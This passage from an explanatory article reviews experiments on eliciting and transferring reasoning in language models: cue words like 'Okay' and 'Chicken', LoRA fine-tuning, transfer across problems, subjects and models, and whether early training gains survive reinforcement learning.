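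The position of "Okay" also mattered. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71%, but inserting it at the start of a later paragraph gave 23% to 30%, worse than leaving it out.

### Making "Chicken" a cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, which could explain why the word works. To test this, Wang and colleagues started from the model at the end of pretraining and repeated a tenth of the mid-training, 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the text. The first was the original. The second replaced every "Okay" with "Chicken". The third did the same, but also replaced the label "Question:" before short quiz questions with "Okay". The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

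| Opening word | Original text | "Chicken" for "Okay" | "Chicken" for "Okay", and "Okay" before quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After training on the original text, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" tended to write about chickens. For example, when asked to factor an expression, it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. With "Okay" attached to quiz questions, that opening made the model ask a new question and ignore the one it was given. When the replacement was repeated with the full 100 billion tokens, the model reached 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% after the original text.

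The traces contained the same reasoning in all three versions, and the best scores were similar, from 32% to 40%. Changing the word changed how to elicit the ability but not how strong it was. A similar edit worked on instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, prompting with "Think duck duck goose" gave a score of 16.5%, about the same as "Think step by step" (14.9%).

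However, a word can become a cue even if it rarely starts a trace. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces and worked as well as "Okay". "Okay" itself kept working after the researchers removed it from mid-training, probably because it was already an effective cue at the end of pretraining. Models seem to learn these cues partly from ordinary writing, in which people also say "hmm" before they think something through. Scores without any cue also rose by 10 to 13 points, and the researchers could not establish why, so small differences between the versions mean little.

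### Few parameters and few examples

Li and colleagues' experiments with damaged traces suggested that connected steps matter more than correct ones. The researchers also found that their student model needed little training. When they used LoRA to update fewer than 5% of its parameters on 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, it scored 86.6% on MATH-500 and 56.0% on OlympiadBench, compared with 87.8% and 56.7% when they updated all the parameters. Training on 7,000 traces worked about as well as training on 17,000.

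The researchers conclude that the student learned patterns of reasoning and needed little new knowledge. This fits elicitation, although 5% of a 32-billion-parameter model can still be more than a billion parameters, enough to store a lot of information. By contrast, LoRA hardly helped the models of Ye, Xu and colleagues, which had no habit of self-correction for training to bring out.

Wang and colleagues made an even smaller change. They used ten problems to work out an edit to a single matrix in Olmo's last layer, so that the model would begin with the cue 95% of the time. This recovered much of the gain from supplying the cue directly.

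Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with repeated sampling. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the original models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On OlympiadBench, one answer from a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original model. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved less than 10% of the problems in eight attempts and improved only marginally with fine-tuning.

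Elicitation predicts this result, but the fine-tuned model could get an equal score by solving different problems. Comparing the two lists of solved problems would be a stronger test. Even if fine-tuning teaches nothing new, it is useful because picking the best of 16 attempts requires knowing the answer.

### What earlier text must have taught

A cue can only bring out an ability that a model already has. Wang and colleagues found no cue that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 0.5% with the prompt that suited Olmo, mostly because 94% of its responses contained no recognisable answer. With four worked examples in the prompt it scored 18.7%, and adding a cue lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, already scored 63%, and a cue added only two or three points.

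According to IBM Research, mid-training on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science raised the same Llama model from 2.6% to 43.1% on MATH-500. Some of that rise must come from learning to state an answer properly, but the final score is far above the 18.7% the model reached with worked examples. Llama needed far more text than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for which a few thousand traces were enough.

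The Olmo experiments provide a more direct measurement, although they had a different purpose. If every response begins with "Okay", any change in accuracy has to come from what the model writes next. With "Okay" supplied, Olmo scored 31.9% after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after 100 billion. The longer mid-training therefore taught the model to reason better once it had started, not just to start more often. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the additional text, because the shorter run ended before the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, had fallen very far.

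Wang and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on 2 billion tokens, with reasoning traces making up either 0.55% or 10% of the text. When given "Okay" as the start of its response, the model scored 19.3% on MATH-500 with few traces and 25.1% with many. When given "The", an opening that the traces did not use, it scored 14.0% and 18.4%. The additional traces therefore improved the reasoning itself by a few points. But they replaced general text as well as other mathematics, so the experiment does not show whether their structure caused the improvement.

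### Harder problems of the same kind

If the model has learned a real skill, its gains should carry beyond the training problems. Four degrees of transfer are worth testing separately: to harder problems of the same kind, to other mathematics, to other subjects, and to other models.

The evidence that gains carry over is best for harder problems, because researchers can generate as many as they need. For example, models that had learned from corrected mistakes in word problems with up to 15 operations did much better on problems with 23 than models that had not.

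In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether a model can discover a better method when the problems get harder. They used arithmetic modulo 11, with scrambled names for the numbers so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on what it had already learned. In half the problems, the model must find a result, such as the outcome of starting with 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 5. In the other half, it must find the starting number, such as the one that gives 6 after the same two operations.

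Each problem can be solved forward or backward. A forward solution carries out the operations in order, using an unknown x if necessary, and then solves an equation. A backward solution starts from the end and undoes each operation. Forward is easier when the question asks for the result, and backward is easier when it asks for the starting number.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five operations. One copy was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three scored about 80%. During reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the mixed model passed 95%. The mixed model had learned to match the method to the question, while the other two never learned the method missing from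 their fine-tuning data.

The variety of methods in the fine-tuning text made little difference to the first test scores but a very large difference to later ones. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they knew, but only when reinforcement learning used harder problems than fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning on problems of similar difficulty did not improve results on harder ones. The study covers one small model and two known methods, and a larger model might find a method missing from its fine-tuning text by itself.

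### Other mathematics

Wang and colleagues chose each cue using only MATH problems, but the cue for Olmo also worked on word problems and competition problems. Gains from training text vary more between types of problem. For example, Zhao and colleagues' scaffold samples raised scores on competition problems but slightly lowered them on elementary ones.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can lower a model's math scores in other languages. Li and colleagues tested their student model on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems. Its score fell from 42.3% to 33.7% after fine-tuning on 17,000 of R1's traces, and scores also fell for every other version they trained. QwQ scored only 19.1%. The student's competition scores rose, so the drop probably came from difficulty with the languages or the answer format rather than a loss of basic arithmetic.

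A gain can depend on the wording of the prompt. The Olmo model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75.0% on MATH-500 with the prompt from its training, which asks for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but 52.8% with another common prompt, which asks for the answer in a box. On GSM8K, the same change lowered its score from 60.5% to 6.3%. Adding the "Okay" cue to the new prompt raised the scores to 77.5% on MATH-500 and 71.7% on GSM8K. The model still had the skill under the new prompt, but often didn't use it without the cue. Testing with only one prompt can therefore badly underestimate how far a gain carries.

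### Other subjects

Programming is the closest subject to mathematics. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Olmo-3-7B's score rose from 50.2% to 69.8% with the "Okay" cue and to 68.5% with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Because the two gains are so similar, the mathematical training may have helped with programming only by teaching the model a better way to begin its answers. For Qwen3-14B, which already scored 86.3%, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score by about two points, while the cue lowered it by four.

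Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, tested models on pronouns, a subject further from mathematics. The study compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its reasoning traces, using six sets of difficult English questions. Some questions asked who "she" or "they" was in a sentence, while others introduced a person with a certain pronoun and tested whether the model kept using it. The fine-tuned models did 31% better in relative terms.

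The result shows that training on step-by-step traces about mathematics, code and logic can help with a task without mathematics. But the improved models were only slightly better than random guessing, so the 31% gain is relative to a low starting score. Gautam attributes part of the gain to better instruction-following. The comparison also includes everything else that DeepSeek's fine-tuning changed. A control group trained on equally long text without formal reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributed.

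Fine-tuning on mathematics and code made little difference on broader tests. After training on R1's traces, Li and colleagues' student model went from 74.1% to 73.0% on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge. Its scores also changed little on school science questions (49.4% to 49.0%) and on following instructions (78.7% to 77.8%). Training on QwQ's traces instead raised its MMLU score to 78.4%, so the choice of teacher may matter.

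For advanced science, text about the subject itself seems hard to replace. In the mid-training experiments that IBM Research describes, models trained on science data during mid-training scored 17 to 28 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, than models given the same data only in later training. Adding science to the mathematics and code in mid-training raised the average over six tests by three to six points, while adding it during reinforcement learning hardly changed the average. If reasoning skills from mathematics carried over fully to science, the science text should have made less difference.

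### Routing as evidence of transfer

Zhao and colleagues argue that scaffold samples could help in other subjects, and they look for signs of this inside their mixture-of-experts models. They gave the models questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and recorded what share of the work went to each of the 64 experts. If P and Q are these shares in two models, and M is their average, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

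JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if every expert has the same share in both models and reaches its maximum, log 2, if the models use entirely different experts.

Leaving out the scaffold samples changed the shares less than leaving out code or mathematics did. Zhao and colleagues take the small change as a sign of transfer, but the shares measure only which experts a model uses, not how well those experts perform, so a model could route history questions to the same experts as before and answer them no better.

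Test scores are more direct evidence. Outside mathematics, the researchers report the effect of scaffold samples only on programming scores, which fell by about 1%. This suggests that the samples did little harm to programming, but it is not evidence that they helped. The paper also mentions possible benefits for program verification, experimental design and causal modelling, but it does not test them. The researchers had already given general-knowledge tests to their models trained without code and without mathematics, and they could have used the same tests to study scaffold samples. They could also have switched off the experts that handle the most mathematics and measured whether scores in another subject fell. A drop would at least show that the two subjects share parts of the model.

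### Other models

The same training text usually helps more than one model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 17,000 traces, and seven improved noticeably. The gains varied widely between models, as they did with the LIMO examples, which barely improved Llama and Granite.

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer, in which one model reads another's trace while answering a question. By itself, Qwen3-0.6B could solve 16% of their AIME problems, and Qwen3-4B could solve 70%. When given a complete trace from a stronger model, weaker reasoning models from three families almost matched that model on AIME without further training. They also came close on other tests, with an average gap of 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and 3.6 points on logic puzzles.

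The weaker models' gains from a trace depended on the subject. When they had to answer immediately, they mostly got AIME problems right only after the trace had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, apparently because they already knew some of the material.

Traces therefore contain information that many models can use. They may still not be good training text for those models, because a student has to learn to write such a trace for a new problem, without a stronger model to supply the intermediate results. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gained little from fine-tuning on R1's traces, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a version with much more training on R1's output could make good use of other models' traces.

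### Whether early gains survive later training

Developers usually train models in more than one stage, so an early gain matters most if it lasts to the end. A gain that comes only from a cue probably won't last, because reinforcement learning can find the cue itself. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on Olmo with and without the cue supplied. The version with the cue started far ahead, but the version without it reached that starting level after about 100 training steps, and the gap largely closed. Qwen3-14B without the cue took about 50 steps to catch up to the same point.

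In experiments by Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, the advantage of starting with code also mostly disappeared after the models went through the same final stage of training on selected text. Later training can evidently supply some of what earlier training left out.

Mid-training has more lasting effects. IBM Research reports that models with the best mid-training averaged 29 to 42 points higher across six tests than models that used the same data only for reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning after mid-training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 43.1% to 64.6% and Granite-3.3-8B from 75.5% to 79.5%. Nemotron-H-8B, whose score had fallen during mid-training, rose from 61.6% to 83.0%. The score just after mid-training was therefore a poor predictor of the final score. How much mid-training contributed to Nemotron's final score is unclear without its MATH-500 score after reinforcement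 learning alone.

Mid-training altered more than 90% of the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning altered about 5%, and its changes were nearly the same whether or not mid-training had come first. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities from earlier stages, but counting altered parameters cannot show what the changes do.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, followed models through every stage of training. Most learned chess, first from human games, then from written-out lines of play, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved at the end. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final score was −0.93 to −0.99, and was strongest after the most reinforcement learning.

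They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions along the way and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with more pretraining improved faster and still performed better at the end. But these versions differed in how much text they were trained on, not in how it was organised.

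The chess models also show that reinforcement learning can promote moves a model rarely makes. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A model that gives a move a 5% probability has a 56% chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts. Earlier training text that makes a good method even slightly likely may therefore give reinforcement learning something to build on, much as the mixture of forward and backward solutions did.

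To compare two texts that differ only in structure, researchers could train a model on each, give both models the same later training, and test them again. The puzzle experiments with backtracking did this on a small scale, and the differences between the models lasted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, so the advantage of scaffold samples could grow, shrink or disappear with later training.
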